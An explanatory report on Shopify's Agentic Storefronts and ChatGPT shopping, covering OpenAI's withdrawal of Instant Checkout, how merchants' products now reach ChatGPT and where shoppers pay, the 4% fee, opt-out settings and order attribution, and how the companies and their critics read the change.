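# Shopify's agentic storefronts in ChatGPT: how they connect shoppers to merchants, and what the evidence shows

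## Buying in ChatGPT before March 2026

Agentic Storefronts is a feature of Shopify, the Canadian company whose software runs online shops for millions of businesses. It supplies a shop's products to ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so that a person who asks for a raincoat may see that shop's raincoats in the answer. When Shopify announced the feature in December 2025, ChatGPT had its own checkout, Instant Checkout, which let shoppers pay without leaving the conversation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew that checkout in March 2026.

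People in the trade classify both features as "agentic commerce", shopping in which an AI assistant finds, compares or buys products for a person. The term is loose and can cover anything from a recommendation to a completed purchase. The market research firm Forrester complained in *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* that companies were defining it in endlessly different ways, and most of what they sold under the name involved less autonomy than "agentic" implies.

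### What Shopify does, and how it earns money

A merchant who signs up with Shopify gets a website, a checkout page, a way to take card payments and a control panel called Shopify Admin, where they manage products, orders and sales channels. A sales channel is any place where shoppers can find the merchant's goods, such as the merchant's own website, a till in a physical shop, a social network or, more recently, an AI assistant. Shopify appeals to small businesses because orders from all these channels arrive in one place.

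Shopify's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, divides its revenue into two streams. "Subscription solutions" are mainly the recurring fees that merchants pay to use the platform. "Merchant solutions" are mainly fees for processing card payments through the company's own service, Shopify Payments, along with currency conversion, loans, shipping labels and advertising. In 2025, subscriptions brought in $2.75 billion and merchant solutions $8.80 billion, according to Retail Insight Network, so about three quarters of Shopify's revenue came from services that merchants use in selling. Shopify does well when its merchants sell more, provided that the orders and payments pass through its systems, so it matters a good deal to Shopify where a ChatGPT user pays.

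The usual measure of merchants' sales is gross merchandise volume (GMV), the total value of the orders Shopify processes, net of refunds and including shipping, duties and value-added tax. Shopify keeps only a small part of GMV. In 2025, GMV was $378.44 billion and revenue was $11.55 billion (Vimal, *Shopify posts 30% revenue growth*, 2026), or about three cents of revenue for each dollar of orders. The number of merchants is a poor guide to the value of their sales, because most merchants use one of the cheaper plans, Basic or Grow, while most GMV comes from the larger businesses on Shopify Plus and the enterprise offerings.

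### Visits, orders and conversion

A referral is a visit that begins with a click on a link elsewhere, such as in a ChatGPT answer. Organic search means visits from a search engine's unpaid results. The conversion rate is the share of visits that end in an order.

Suppose that a candle shop gets 1,000 visits in a week and that every order is worth $60:

| Where the visit began | Visits | Orders | Conversion rate | GMV |
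|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic search | 500 | 10 | 2% | $600 |
| A link in ChatGPT | 50 | 2 | 4% | $120 |
| Advertisements, emails, typed addresses | 450 | 8 | 1.8% | $480 |
| All visits | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | $1,200 |

The shop's visitors from ChatGPT are twice as likely to buy as its visitors from search, but search brings in five times as much money. If ChatGPT visits doubled the next week and converted at the same rate, the shop would gain two orders. ChatGPT visits are so few that one more or one fewer customer would change their conversion rate by two percentage points.

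A purchase completed inside ChatGPT does not fit the table, because the shopper never visits the store. A conversion rate for such purchases has to be based on another count, such as the number of people who saw the product or pressed the button to buy it.

### Instant Checkout

ChatGPT's earlier shopping feature recommended products and linked to merchants' websites, where users had to complete the purchase, much as with a Google search (Kahn, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, 2025). On September 29, 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the United States, which let users buy some products within ChatGPT.

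OpenAI's launch post, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), describes how purchases worked. A user asked a shopping question, such as which running shoes were best for under $100, and ChatGPT showed products from across the web. If a product supported Instant Checkout, the user could tap "Buy", confirm the order, address and payment details, and continue the conversation. Subscribers could pay with the card OpenAI already had on file. Free, Plus and Pro users could all use the feature, but each order could contain only one item. OpenAI said it would next add baskets with several items, more merchants and more countries.

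The merchant, not OpenAI, sold the goods and was the "merchant of record", the business formally responsible for the sale. The checkout inside the chat ran on systems from Stripe, a payments company. Once the buyer chose a payment method, Stripe issued a Shared Payment Token, a code that stands in for the card details and works only for one merchant and one total. ChatGPT sent the token and the order details to the merchant's computer system, and the merchant accepted or declined the order. If it accepted, it charged the payment method through Stripe or another processor, worked out the sales tax, shipped the goods and handled any returns. For each completed purchase, the merchant paid OpenAI a fee, which the launch post described only as small.

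ChatGPT and the merchant exchanged messages using the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI and Stripe developed to connect ChatGPT users with merchants. Other AI companies can also use it. Michelle Fradin, a product lead for ChatGPT, told Goldman that OpenAI had accepted this to make adoption easy for merchants and developers (*How OpenAI and Stripe’s latest move could blow up online shopping*, 2025).

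OpenAI compared ChatGPT's role in Instant Checkout to that of a personal shopper. This slightly overstated its role, because the user had to confirm each step before it happened. Instant Checkout was closer to an ordinary checkout form inside ChatGPT than to a delegated purchase, in which an AI agent places the order itself with the person's permission. Kahn found it easy to imagine that people would one day let ChatGPT make delegated purchases without checking back with them.

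OpenAI said that its product results were unsponsored and that items with Instant Checkout got no preference. When several merchants sold the same product, however, ChatGPT ranked the merchants partly by whether they had Instant Checkout enabled, along with factors such as price, quality and availability. Fortune later updated Kahn's article to distinguish the choice of product from the choice of merchant. A shop that sold the same trainers as many others therefore had a reason to enable Instant Checkout even if it cared little about the checkout itself.

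### The first partners

On launch day, shoppers could buy only from US sellers on Etsy. OpenAI said that over a million Shopify merchants, including Glossier, SKIMS, Spanx and Vuori, were "coming soon".

Shopify (2025) described the plan more broadly the same day, referring to "millions of merchants" and sales with "no links or redirects, just seamless commerce". It said orders would arrive in the Shopify Admin with a record of where they came from, and each merchant would decide whether shoppers used Instant Checkout or went to the online store. But BetaKit's *Shopify merchants to sell directly through OpenAI’s ChatGPT with new partnership* reported that, according to a spokesperson, Shopify was starting with an early-access program for a select group that included Glossier, Spanx and Steve Madden.

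For merchants who got access, Shopify Payments supported the checkout and orders flowed back into Shopify. Forrester considered this a meaningful advantage over similar checkouts. It also suited Shopify's business model, because the payment and order record would stay with Shopify even if the shopper never saw a Shopify page.

Walmart, the largest of the early partners, followed on October 14. Walmart (2025) said that its customers would "soon" be able to shop through Instant Checkout, and Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart Becomes Latest Retailer to Join ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2025) reported that this would start later that fall and include Sam's Club, the company's warehouse chain. Walmart later sold products inside ChatGPT, and Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported a company executive's comparison of those purchases with sales on Walmart's website.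 By early March 2026, at most a few dozen of the million Shopify merchants were live.

### Agentic Storefronts

Early in that rollout, on December 10, Shopify (2025) introduced Agentic Storefronts as part of a twice-yearly batch of product updates. AI assistants recommend products more reliably when they have structured, current information about them, and Fradin had advised merchants to supply as much of it as they could. But a merchant who wanted to appear in several assistants faced building and maintaining a separate connection to each. Agentic Storefronts would let merchants complete one setup in the Admin and then switch individual assistants on or off. The first assistants would be ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity.

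Agentic storefronts rely on Shopify Catalog, a structured database of merchants' products that AI assistants can query. Shopify's software infers each product's category and extracts attributes from its description. It also combines variants, so that a shirt in five colors need not appear as five shirts, and groups identical items so that shoppers don't see duplicates. Prices and stock levels stay current across the assistants. Merchants can add their return policies and answers to common questions through a separate app. Each order appears in the Admin with the name of the assistant that led to it. Shopify later extended the catalog service to merchants who run their shops on other companies' software.

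On payment, Shopify repeated its September promise that merchants could let customers buy in the chat or send them to the online store, and would be the merchant of record either way. Its announcement used the present tense to describe customers buying "live directly in the conversation", but most merchants couldn't yet sell that way in ChatGPT that winter. BetaKit's *Shopify merchants can now sell products through AI chatbots* was more accurate in its opening sentence, which described products that shoppers could now discover on AI platforms.

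Agentic Storefronts combined two services that could be separated. Shopify ran the supply of product information, while payment inside ChatGPT depended on OpenAI continuing to offer it.

### The withdrawal of Instant Checkout

As late as February 16, 2026, Digital Commerce 360's *OpenAI expands agentic commerce push* described OpenAI's in-chat checkout, open standard and deals with payment companies as parts of a broader strategy to build commerce into AI.

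A little over two weeks later, on Wednesday, March 4, OpenAI "quietly removed" the checkout for Shopify merchants and other retailers, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. The news became public the next day, when the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back its shopping plans. Instead of buying directly from the product listings in ChatGPT's search results, shoppers would check out in ChatGPT apps, which retailers and other companies build to run inside ChatGPT.

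OpenAI confirmed the change to The Information and to the travel news site Skift, which reported it in *ChatGPT Bails on Transactions*. "Instant checkout is moving to apps," a spokesperson told The Information. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* printed more of the statement. Shares in travel agencies rose, because investors had feared that people would start to book trips inside chatbots. Jain's *Online travel stocks rise after report that OpenAI to scale back* (2026) reports that Expedia's shares rose by more than 12% that Thursday and those of Booking Holdings by 8%.

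It is less clear whether the change was permanent. Retail Systems called it a pause, while Forrester noted the word "temporary" in OpenAI's statement but concluded that checkout within ChatGPT was "now gone". The date of March 4 comes from Forrester, which gave no source for it. The spokesperson described a move in progress, so the feature may have been withdrawn more gradually than a single date suggests.

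OpenAI would keep working with Stripe on ACP, now to support purchases in apps, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*. Instacart, Target, Expedia and Booking.com already had apps in ChatGPT. On March 11, The Information published a second report, which said OpenAI was now concentrating its commerce work on retailers' apps, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*.

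A shop with no app of its own was left with only a link to its website, as before September. Shopify told Forrester on Friday, March 6, that it was still sending its merchants' products to ChatGPT, but its web page about selling there now redirected visitors to the Shopify homepage.

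## The March 2026 email and how a purchase now works

On March 11, a week after OpenAI removed Instant Checkout, Shopify emailed its merchants to say that ChatGPT would join Agentic Storefronts later that month. "Buyers can find your products and complete purchases inside ChatGPT," the company wrote, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026). The channel would launch by default for each store, and merchants could change its settings in the Shopify Admin. Digital Commerce 360 reported that the email also linked to updated terms of service for Agentic Storefronts.

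The promise was confusing because OpenAI had just withdrawn the feature that let shoppers pay Shopify merchants inside ChatGPT. On the day of the email, The Information reported that OpenAI was moving purchases to ChatGPT apps and that Shopify did not plan to build one.

OpenAI told Modern Retail that "complete purchases inside ChatGPT" meant that shoppers could discover products there and then buy them, but the payment would not go through Instant Checkout. That explanation doesn't fit the email well. Shopify had promised in one sentence that shoppers could find products and complete purchases in ChatGPT, and under OpenAI's reading they could only find products there.

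Shopify told Digital Commerce 360 that buyers would find products in ChatGPT and pay on the merchant's online store. The store would open in an in-app browser for mobile app users and in a new tab for people using ChatGPT on the web.

### In what sense "inside ChatGPT" was true

An in-app browser opens web pages in a window inside another app, so the user doesn't have to switch to Safari or Chrome. When a shopper taps a product in the ChatGPT app, the shop's website opens in such a window, and the conversation is still there when the window closes.

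On a phone, a purchase happened "inside ChatGPT" only in the sense that the shopper never had to leave the app. The page belonged to the merchant, and Shopify's checkout took the payment. On a desktop computer, even that wasn't true, because the shop opened in a new tab, like any other web link. Shopify distinguishes between the app and the web, not between phones and computers, so a person who uses ChatGPT in a phone's browser would presumably get a new tab too.

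Shopify still gives conflicting accounts of where the shopper pays. *How agentic commerce works*, its guide for merchants, says in one passage that the shopper pays "without needing to navigate to the merchant's storefront" and in another that a ChatGPT buyer pays on the merchant's online store through an in-app browser. *Agentic Storefronts*, its marketing page, names ChatGPT and Gemini and then promises that shoppers "discover and buy without leaving the chat". That is a fair description of Microsoft Copilot and of AI Mode, Google's conversational search, where some merchants can sell through a checkout embedded in the assistant, but it describes ChatGPT poorly, especially on a desktop.

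Users now check out on the merchant's online store, according to OpenAI's help page *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*.

### One order, step by step

A hypothetical shop in Vermont sells bicycle bags on Shopify. Its best seller is an $80 waterproof pannier, a bag that clips to the rack over a bike's rear wheel, and shipping is free. A woman in Oregon, which has no sales tax, wants something that will keep her laptop dry on the way to work.

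The shop's owner first lists the pannier in the Shopify Admin, as for any other sale, with a title, description, photographs, colors, price and the number in stock. If the store and the product qualify, Shopify automatically adds the pannier to Shopify Catalog. Shopify says the conditions can include supported markets, product policies, a price above zero and other quality or safety requirements.

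When Shopify's software fills in the pannier's category and attributes, it may infer details that aren't in the description. Shopify's guide gives the example of a candle listed under home decor, which the software might identify from purchase patterns as a popular Mother's Day gift. Merchants can't edit every inferred attribute directly. To correct one they can't edit, they have to improve the title, description or photographs and let the software infer it again.

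The woman opens the ChatGPT app and asks for a waterproof bag for commuting by bike, under $100, with room for a laptop. According to Shopify, an AI assistant can search the Catalog for products that match a request and receive a list with their prices, stock, variants and attributes. It can also look up the current record of one product, for instance when the woman asks whether the pannier comes in yellow. ChatGPT, not Shopify, determines which products she sees, in what order and with what description, so the pannier may not appear even if it is in the Catalog. ChatGPT may also combine the Catalog's data with information from elsewhere on the web.

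Shopify describes real-time requests to the Catalog, but ChatGPT's shopping results may depend on a copy of the data that Shopify sends to OpenAI. A merchant who examined ChatGPT's product cards in August found links labeled "feed" and "openai_catalog", according to the merchant's post on Shopify's developer forum, *Merchant present and ranking in Global Catalog* (2026). If ChatGPT does use a copy, a product can be in Shopify's database but missing from OpenAI's.

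The woman taps the pannier and the shop's website opens in the in-app browser. The Shopify links that the forum merchant examined led to product pages for specific variants, so she probably lands on the page for the yellow pannier and still has to add it to her basket. Like any other visitor to the shop, she can then read the returns policy, add a rain cover, or close the window and decide later.

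A shopper who buys goes through the shop's usual Shopify checkout. Shopify calculates any tax, checks the order for fraud and processes the payment. Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, said in a video that the store's subscriptions, bundles and payment preferences carry over, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify stores are now shoppable inside ChatGPT (again, LOL)* (2026). The shop is the merchant of record, as it would have been under Instant Checkout.

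The order then appears in the Shopify Admin with ChatGPT as its source, and the owner packs the pannier and ships it.

### How this differs from Instant Checkout

The woman could have bought the same pannier through Instant Checkout if the shop had been one of the few Shopify merchants in the pilot. She would have confirmed the order in the conversation without seeing the shop's website.

| | Instant Checkout for Shopify merchants | ChatGPT in Agentic Storefronts |
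|---|---|---|
| Where the shopper pays | In the ChatGPT conversation | On the merchant's store, in an in-app browser or a new tab |
| Who sees the customer | ChatGPT handles the visit and the merchant receives an order | The merchant, from the product page onward |
| Items in an order | One at launch | As many as the store allows |
| Upsells and loyalty offers | Not part of the purchase | The store's own |
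| Discounts, bundles and subscriptions | Only what ChatGPT's checkout could handle | The store's own |
| Fee to OpenAI | 4% of the sale | None |
| Payment processing | Shopify Payments required | The store's usual processor |
| What the merchant must build | Nothing, but it needed a place in the pilot | Nothing |

The row on upsells relies partly on eCommerce Fastlane's merchant guide *Shopify Agentic Storefronts* (2026). The guide describes the old purchase as a few product cards and a single action, with no room for a shop's loyalty program or offers of additional products. An upsell for the pannier might be a prompt to add the rain cover for $12. The shop can now show that prompt because the woman pays on its website.

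Checkouts inside other assistants still have some of the old limits. The agency Shugert warns that a merchant's tracking code, marketing sign-ups and abandoned-basket reminders may not work in them. These problems should not affect ChatGPT purchases, because shoppers use the store's own checkout.

Many articles mention the 4% fee without making clear who charged it or for what. The best evidence is in Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*. OpenAI confirmed to Forrester that it was charging Shopify merchants 4% when customers completed checkout in ChatGPT. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Shopify introduces 4% Agentic Commerce fee* attributes the charge to Shopify in its headline but to OpenAI in its text.

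Merchants paid this on top of the cost of processing the payment. Forrester notes that processing through Shopify Payments, which Instant Checkout required, commonly costs 2.9% plus 30 cents, though it varies. On the $80 pannier, the shop would have paid $3.20 to OpenAI and $2.62 for processing, a total of $5.82, or 7.3% of the price. It now pays only the $2.62. Because of the fixed 30 cents, the old charges took a larger share of the price on cheaper goods. On a $15 bicycle bell, they would have totaled about $1.34, or almost 9%.

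Shopify tells merchants that Agentic Storefronts carries no transaction fees beyond standard processing rates. This is consistent with what OpenAI told Forrester, since the 4% fee applied to purchases completed in ChatGPT, and shoppers now complete their purchases on the merchant's website. eCommerce Fastlane reports in its guide to the new design that there are no additional transaction fees, but a few paragraphs later it lists a 4% OpenAI fee with a 30-day free trial. The most likely explanation is that the figure was left over from Instant Checkout.

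The end of the fee may also explain why Shopify could turn the channel on by default. Payments Industry Intelligence reported that, under the earlier arrangement, merchants' products would appear automatically on AI platforms that charged nothing extra, but merchants had to opt in to any that charged a fee. Once ChatGPT stopped taking a share of each sale, Shopify could turn the channel on for everyone without committing merchants to a new fee.

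### The launch on March 24

The new arrangement went live on March 24. OpenAI announced it as part of a redesign of ChatGPT's shopping features, which let users browse products visually, upload a picture to find similar items and compare products side by side. The redesign would reach users of the free, Go, Plus and Pro plans that week, according to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). Shopify merchants did not need to do anything, because their product data already reached ChatGPT through the Catalog.

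OpenAI said the first version of Instant Checkout had not offered enough flexibility, so merchants would use their own checkouts while the company concentrated on helping people find products.

March 24 is better understood as the start of a rollout than as the day every shop appeared. The Paypers' *Shopify launches Agentic Storefronts across major AI platforms* described a rollout that began that week and also included Copilot, AI Mode and Google's Gemini app. eCommerce Fastlane mentioned merchants who had synchronization problems at launch, and told those who couldn't find the channel in their Admin that their store might still be waiting.

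The number of merchants that gained access is uncertain. "Millions of Shopify merchants are open for business in ChatGPT," Mani Fazeli, a vice president of product at Shopify, said in OpenAI's announcement, and Shopify also uses "millions" in its guide. Many articles give a figure of 5.6 million, which eCommerce Fastlane attributes to a Shopify announcement. That figure is in neither Fazeli's statement nor Shopify's guide, so "millions" is the safer description. Even an exact count would not show how many of these merchants ChatGPT recommends or how many have sold anything there.

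### Which stores qualify

According to Shopify, any merchant in the Catalog who sells to buyers in the United States qualifies for ChatGPT, wherever the store is. A Toronto shop that ships to Chicago is eligible, but one that ships only within Canada is not. eCommerce Fastlane described the launch as one for eligible merchants in the United States, which is too narrow.

The rules for Google are stricter. Only selected shops based in the United States can sell through AI Mode and the Gemini app, though Shopify says it is extending access.

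### Opting out

Shopify applies the default launch to new channels as they arrive, although the March email presented it as happening once, for one channel. According to *Shopify AI channels*, a summary of Shopify's documentation by the software vendor Bily, the default setting in the Admin is "Allow Shopify to manage for me". While it is on, every available AI channel is active, checkout is active inside every assistant that supports it, and Shopify enrolls the store in future channels automatically. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) reported in October that when Meta became a channel, Shopify shared eligible stores' products with it on launch day under this setting.

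A merchant can turn the setting off and choose channels individually. For Copilot and Google, the merchant decides whether the assistant may use the store's Catalog data and whether shoppers may pay inside the assistant. ChatGPT has no checkout setting because shoppers always pay on the merchant's store. Shopify had told merchants in September and December that they would be able to choose between the two kinds of checkout, but it no longer offers that choice for ChatGPT. Shopify says merchants can control whether ChatGPT receives order data through the Catalog.

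Blocking ChatGPT has limited effects. The products stay in the Catalog, which Shopify still uses for search within stores and for its own shopping app, Shop. Shopify says on its help page that merchants can't opt out of the Catalog itself. Data can take up to seven days to stop flowing to a blocked channel, according to Bily, and the block doesn't necessarily stop web crawlers, which automatically copy public web pages, from reaching the products. ChatGPT would lose Shopify's structured, current product data, but it could still find the pannier on the shop's website and link to it.

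Shugert reports that new terms in May 2026 expanded what Shopify's AI partners may do with merchants' product data. A merchant who kept the default settings in March may therefore be sharing the same catalog on broader terms than those linked in the email.

### How Shopify attributes an order to ChatGPT

When the woman taps the pannier, the web address that opens ends with tags that record where the visit came from. The forum merchant's orders from ChatGPT all had the source tag "chatgpt.com". Orders that began with a product card in ChatGPT's shopping results also had the tag "feed", while those that began with a plain link in one of ChatGPT's written answers did not.

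Merchants originally saw the results as a source beside each order. On May 11, Shopify gave Agentic Storefronts its own page in the Admin, which shows performance by AI channel, the search queries for which a store's products rank, and suggestions for improving product data, according to *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (Shopify, 2026). The performance figures are sales, orders, online store visits and the store's conversion rate. Bily notes that these figures are not yet available to "headless" stores, whose customer-facing websites run separately from Shopify's store software.

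Bily also points out that Shopify's sales total for an AI channel combines purchases by shoppers who followed a link to the store with purchases made inside the assistant. Copilot's figures are hard to interpret because some of its buyers never visit the store and so aren't included in the visit count. All ChatGPT buyers now visit the store, so a merchant can divide orders by visits to get an ordinary conversion rate.

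The same tags helped the forum merchant diagnose a problem. The merchant's US motorcycle parts store has about 21,000 active products and had been getting 3 to 11 visits a day from ChatGPT. On July 25, 2026, those visits dropped to almost zero, although traffic from other sources was healthy and every check in the Shopify Admin passed.

*Merchant present and ranking in Global Catalog* describes the merchant's searches for a particular tire. In Shopify's own Catalog, the store came fourth of 20, with the tire in stock at $133.99. ChatGPT's shopping results for the same tire listed ten other merchants but not the store, although its price would have been the second lowest. Several of those merchants were also on Shopify, so ChatGPT was receiving data for other Shopify stores. On August 24 one order arrived from ChatGPT, but without the "feed" tag. It came from an ordinary link, shortly after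 ChatGPT's web crawler revisited the site.

The merchant suspected that the cause was a change OpenAI had made to its product data format around July 21. This would fit the dates, but the tests can't confirm it. They do show that a store can pass all of Shopify's checks and still be missing from ChatGPT's shopping results.

Neither company's support staff could resolve the problem. Shopify's staff told the merchant that the products were going to ChatGPT, but could not provide any record of the transfer and suggested contacting ChatGPT's support. OpenAI's help page states that its support staff cannot manage a merchant's product catalog, store settings or order reports, and refers merchants to Shopify. This is one store's experience, and the cause may have been unusual. But any merchant with a similar problem would face the same division of responsibility. Shopify supplies the data, OpenAI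 determines what appears, and the merchant can inspect only Shopify's part.

### Brands without a Shopify store

Companies that run their online shops on other software can add their products to Shopify Catalog through Shopify's Agentic plan, and Shopify supplies those products to the same AI assistants. Shopify announced the plan in January with a waiting list and opened it to all brands with the March launch, Shopifreaks reported. A brand can begin with a few products and keep its existing systems for tax, orders and product information.

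The plan has no monthly fee. When a brand sells through Shopify's checkout, for instance inside Copilot, it pays Shopify's standard payment rates. For a sale from ChatGPT, however, Shopify says the shopper pays on the brand's own website and the brand's existing payment company processes the transaction.

On those terms, Shopify seems to earn nothing directly from a ChatGPT sale by one of these brands. If the Vermont bag shop ran on other software and used the Agentic plan, Shopify would supply the data ChatGPT used to show the pannier to the woman in Oregon, but another company would collect the $2.62. Shopify does get a fuller Catalog and a relationship with a brand that may later sell through assistants where Shopify handles the payment.

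Large retailers can also reach ChatGPT without Shopify. Target, Sephora, Best Buy, Wayfair and others send their product data through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI extended in March to cover finding products as well as buying them. OpenAI also accepts these feeds through other companies, such as Salesforce and Stripe. According to OpenAI, Walmart introduced its own ChatGPT app on the day of the launch, with linked customer accounts, loyalty benefits and Walmart's own payment system. An app like this gives a retailer more control over what happens inside ChatGPT, but the retailer has to build it, while Shopify merchants can appear in ChatGPT without one.

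### Advertising and purchases by agents

In September 2026, Shopify merchants in the United States became able to connect their stores to ChatGPT's advertising system and promote their products there, according to *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (Nichols, 2026). This adds to the existing arrangement without replacing it. The Vermont shop no longer pays OpenAI a share of each sale, but it can now pay to advertise in ChatGPT.

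The other development is the delegated purchase, which an AI agent makes for the shopper. In September, Shopify extended a set of tools for AI agents into its checkout. An agent working in a web browser can now update a shopper's checkout and place the order once the shopper confirms it (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*). On November 13, OpenAI introduced a way for its own agents to pay without seeing the user's card details. Every purchase requires a security check. The service is initially available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through an OpenAI product called dots.

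This again makes it possible for shoppers to buy through ChatGPT without visiting a shop themselves, but by a different route from Instant Checkout. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that the new payment method is designed to work with businesses' existing systems, and asks websites to make sure they don't block legitimate agents by mistake. If the woman in Oregon sent an agent to buy her pannier this way, it would have to use the shop's own checkout, as she did.

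## How Shopify, OpenAI and their critics read the change

By the end of March 2026, it was fairly clear that Shopify merchants' products would keep appearing in ChatGPT and that shoppers would pay on the merchants' own sites. People disagreed about whether this change was a retreat, a correction or a pause.

OpenAI explained both designs in nearly the same words, so the companies' own explanations don't settle how to read the change. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, Fidji Simo, its CEO of Applications, said in Stripe's announcement that the protocol behind it would let businesses "meet people where they are". When OpenAI dropped the feature, a spokesperson told Modern Retail that the company wanted "to better meet merchants and users where they are".

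### Shopify: the sale belongs in the merchant's store

Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, promised merchants at the March launch that "your relationship with your customers is yours, always", as Shopifreaks reported. Under Instant Checkout, OpenAI gave merchants only the information they needed to complete an order. This protected shoppers, as OpenAI said, but it left merchants knowing less about their customers.

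Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market research firm Circana, made the retailer's case more bluntly in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026): "Why would I want to give someone else control of my customer base?" Cohen thought a retailer that did so would become a commodity business, supplying the item a customer had already picked with no chance to suggest another.

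Shopify's investors had a different worry: if an AI assistant finds the product, compares it with others and perhaps sells it, Shopify might become infrastructure that another company could replace. On the May 5 earnings call, an analyst asked whether integrations such as ChatGPT's could push Shopify into the background. Finkelstein answered that AI agents do not bypass Shopify because they connect to it directly, according to Dolphin Research's condensed account of the call, *SHOP (Trans)* (2026). He said recent changes in the industry had shown how much a merchant's own storefront matters, and that ChatGPT's in-app browser in effect put a Shopify store inside the chat. When asked later what Shopify would earn when people check out in new places, the company replied that a purchase in that browser has the same economics as any other purchase on a Shopify store.

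The point about economics is sound for merchants who use Shopify Payments. Shopify earns the same processing fee on an $80 pannier whether the buyer came from ChatGPT, a search engine or a leaflet. The point is less sound for brands that only list their products through the Agentic plan, since another company handles their payments. Shopify also overstated its role when it told analysts that people who shop in ChatGPT are browsing Shopify's catalog, because ChatGPT also uses other retailers' product data.

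Some of this is hindsight. In September 2025 Shopify was advertising purchases with "no links or redirects", and it was OpenAI that decided to bring the links back. Shopify has consistently wanted the order and the payment to pass through its systems, wherever the shopper is. Finkelstein told investors in May that merchants could sell in ChatGPT, Copilot and Google "all from one single system of record", and Digital Commerce 360 read the new arrangement as a sign that Shopify put a high priority on controlling merchants' data. A checkout on the merchant's store serves Shopify's aim well, but the company could accept other kinds.

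That flexibility is in tension with the promise about customer relationships. Meta's shopping agent can place an order for someone who never opens the merchant's website. Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites*, left open whether this would be a windfall for merchants or slowly erode their power, because nobody had disclosed the terms. Shopify itself made such orders easier in September by opening its checkout to agents that work in a shopper's browser. The change reached every Shopify store at once, and McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, found nothing in the documentation about how a merchant could turn it off.

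Shopify's best reply is that these orders still go through its checkout, whether the shopper or an agent fills in the form. On the third-quarter earnings call, Finkelstein presented Shop Pay, the company's service for paying with saved card details, as the wallet an agent would use, Digital Commerce 360 reported. This is a good answer for investors but a weaker one for the owner of the bag shop in Vermont, who gets the order and the money but has no chance to show the customer a rain cover. An agent can bypass a merchant's pages and still use Shopify, and Finkelstein's reply in May addressed only the risk to Shopify.

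### OpenAI: help people choose, and let merchants take the payment

OpenAI opened its March 24 announcement by arguing that buying on the web is easy for people who know what they want, and that the trouble comes earlier, while they are jumping between tabs and reading the same "best of" lists. That seems right. A conversation can help someone work out which bag would suit a laptop and a wet commute. Once she has chosen a pannier, ChatGPT can add little to a checkout page that already works.

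As for payment, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to give merchants "options for how they convert consumers", meaning how they turn shoppers into buyers. A merchant could send shoppers to its own website or build a ChatGPT app. The spokesperson who had talked to Modern Retail earlier that month said purchases could happen "more seamlessly" in apps.

OpenAI gave little explanation for the change, and the retailers in a later Modern Retail article made a better case for it. An Instacart order includes many groceries and has to account for substitutions for out-of-stock items, dietary preferences and a budget. Clayton Nelson of Expedia said that travelers want to book with a trusted brand that will look after them if something goes wrong. CarMax wanted to show its whole inventory with upfront prices, and Etsy expected an app to give it more control than the Instant Checkout template had. A single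 payment form for groceries, hotel rooms and used cars would have to be either very complex or too limited for most of them.

But the apps were hardly ready to take over in March. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reported on March 12 that the new model moved the development work onto retailers, and that only Instacart's app supported direct checkout. Two weeks later, Modern Retail reported that Instacart's app, like the Lowe's app, linked to the company's own website for payment. If the later report is right, almost no app could take a purchase when OpenAI announced that purchases were moving to apps. Walmart's app launched on March 24, at first only for people using ChatGPT in a web browser.

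An app would make little sense for a small bag shop, but OpenAI can fairly reply that the shop doesn't need one. OpenAI argues for letting merchants choose, and that argument holds even if only large companies ever build apps.

A less friendly reading is that "flexibility" was a euphemism for poor sales. The Information had reported that OpenAI's staff realized people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there, which OpenAI's post did not mention. Both explanations could be true, because people may not use an inflexible checkout. More flexibility would fix a bad checkout, but it wouldn't help if shoppers preferred to pay somewhere else.

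"Discovery first" is also not a settled policy. OpenAI's developer documentation still described Instant Checkout as available to approved partners after the March announcement, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. On November 11, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described OpenAI as steering its business tools toward helping people find products. Two days later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service for its agents. Chaya Nayak, OpenAI's product lead for monetization and payments, told CNBC that this was "the next step" after product discovery, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

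OpenAI probably doesn't need to rush these steps. It earned a fee from Instant Checkout only when somebody bought something, but the advertising that Nichols reported in September lets it earn money from Shopify merchants while their customers are still looking.

### The case for paying in the chat

Hardly anyone defended Instant Checkout as it stood after March 2026. Those who still want people to buy through an assistant say the first version was a poor attempt at a good idea.

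The idea is that shoppers may give up at each page between deciding to buy something and paying for it, so removing pages should lead to more completed purchases. Suppose 100 people have decided to buy the pannier, four steps remain, and one in ten of the remaining shoppers drops out at each step. About 66 will finish. If the assistant cuts the four steps to two, 81 will. Nayak made the same argument when she told CNBC that if people have found something they are excited to buy, OpenAI wants "to get them through to that endpoint".

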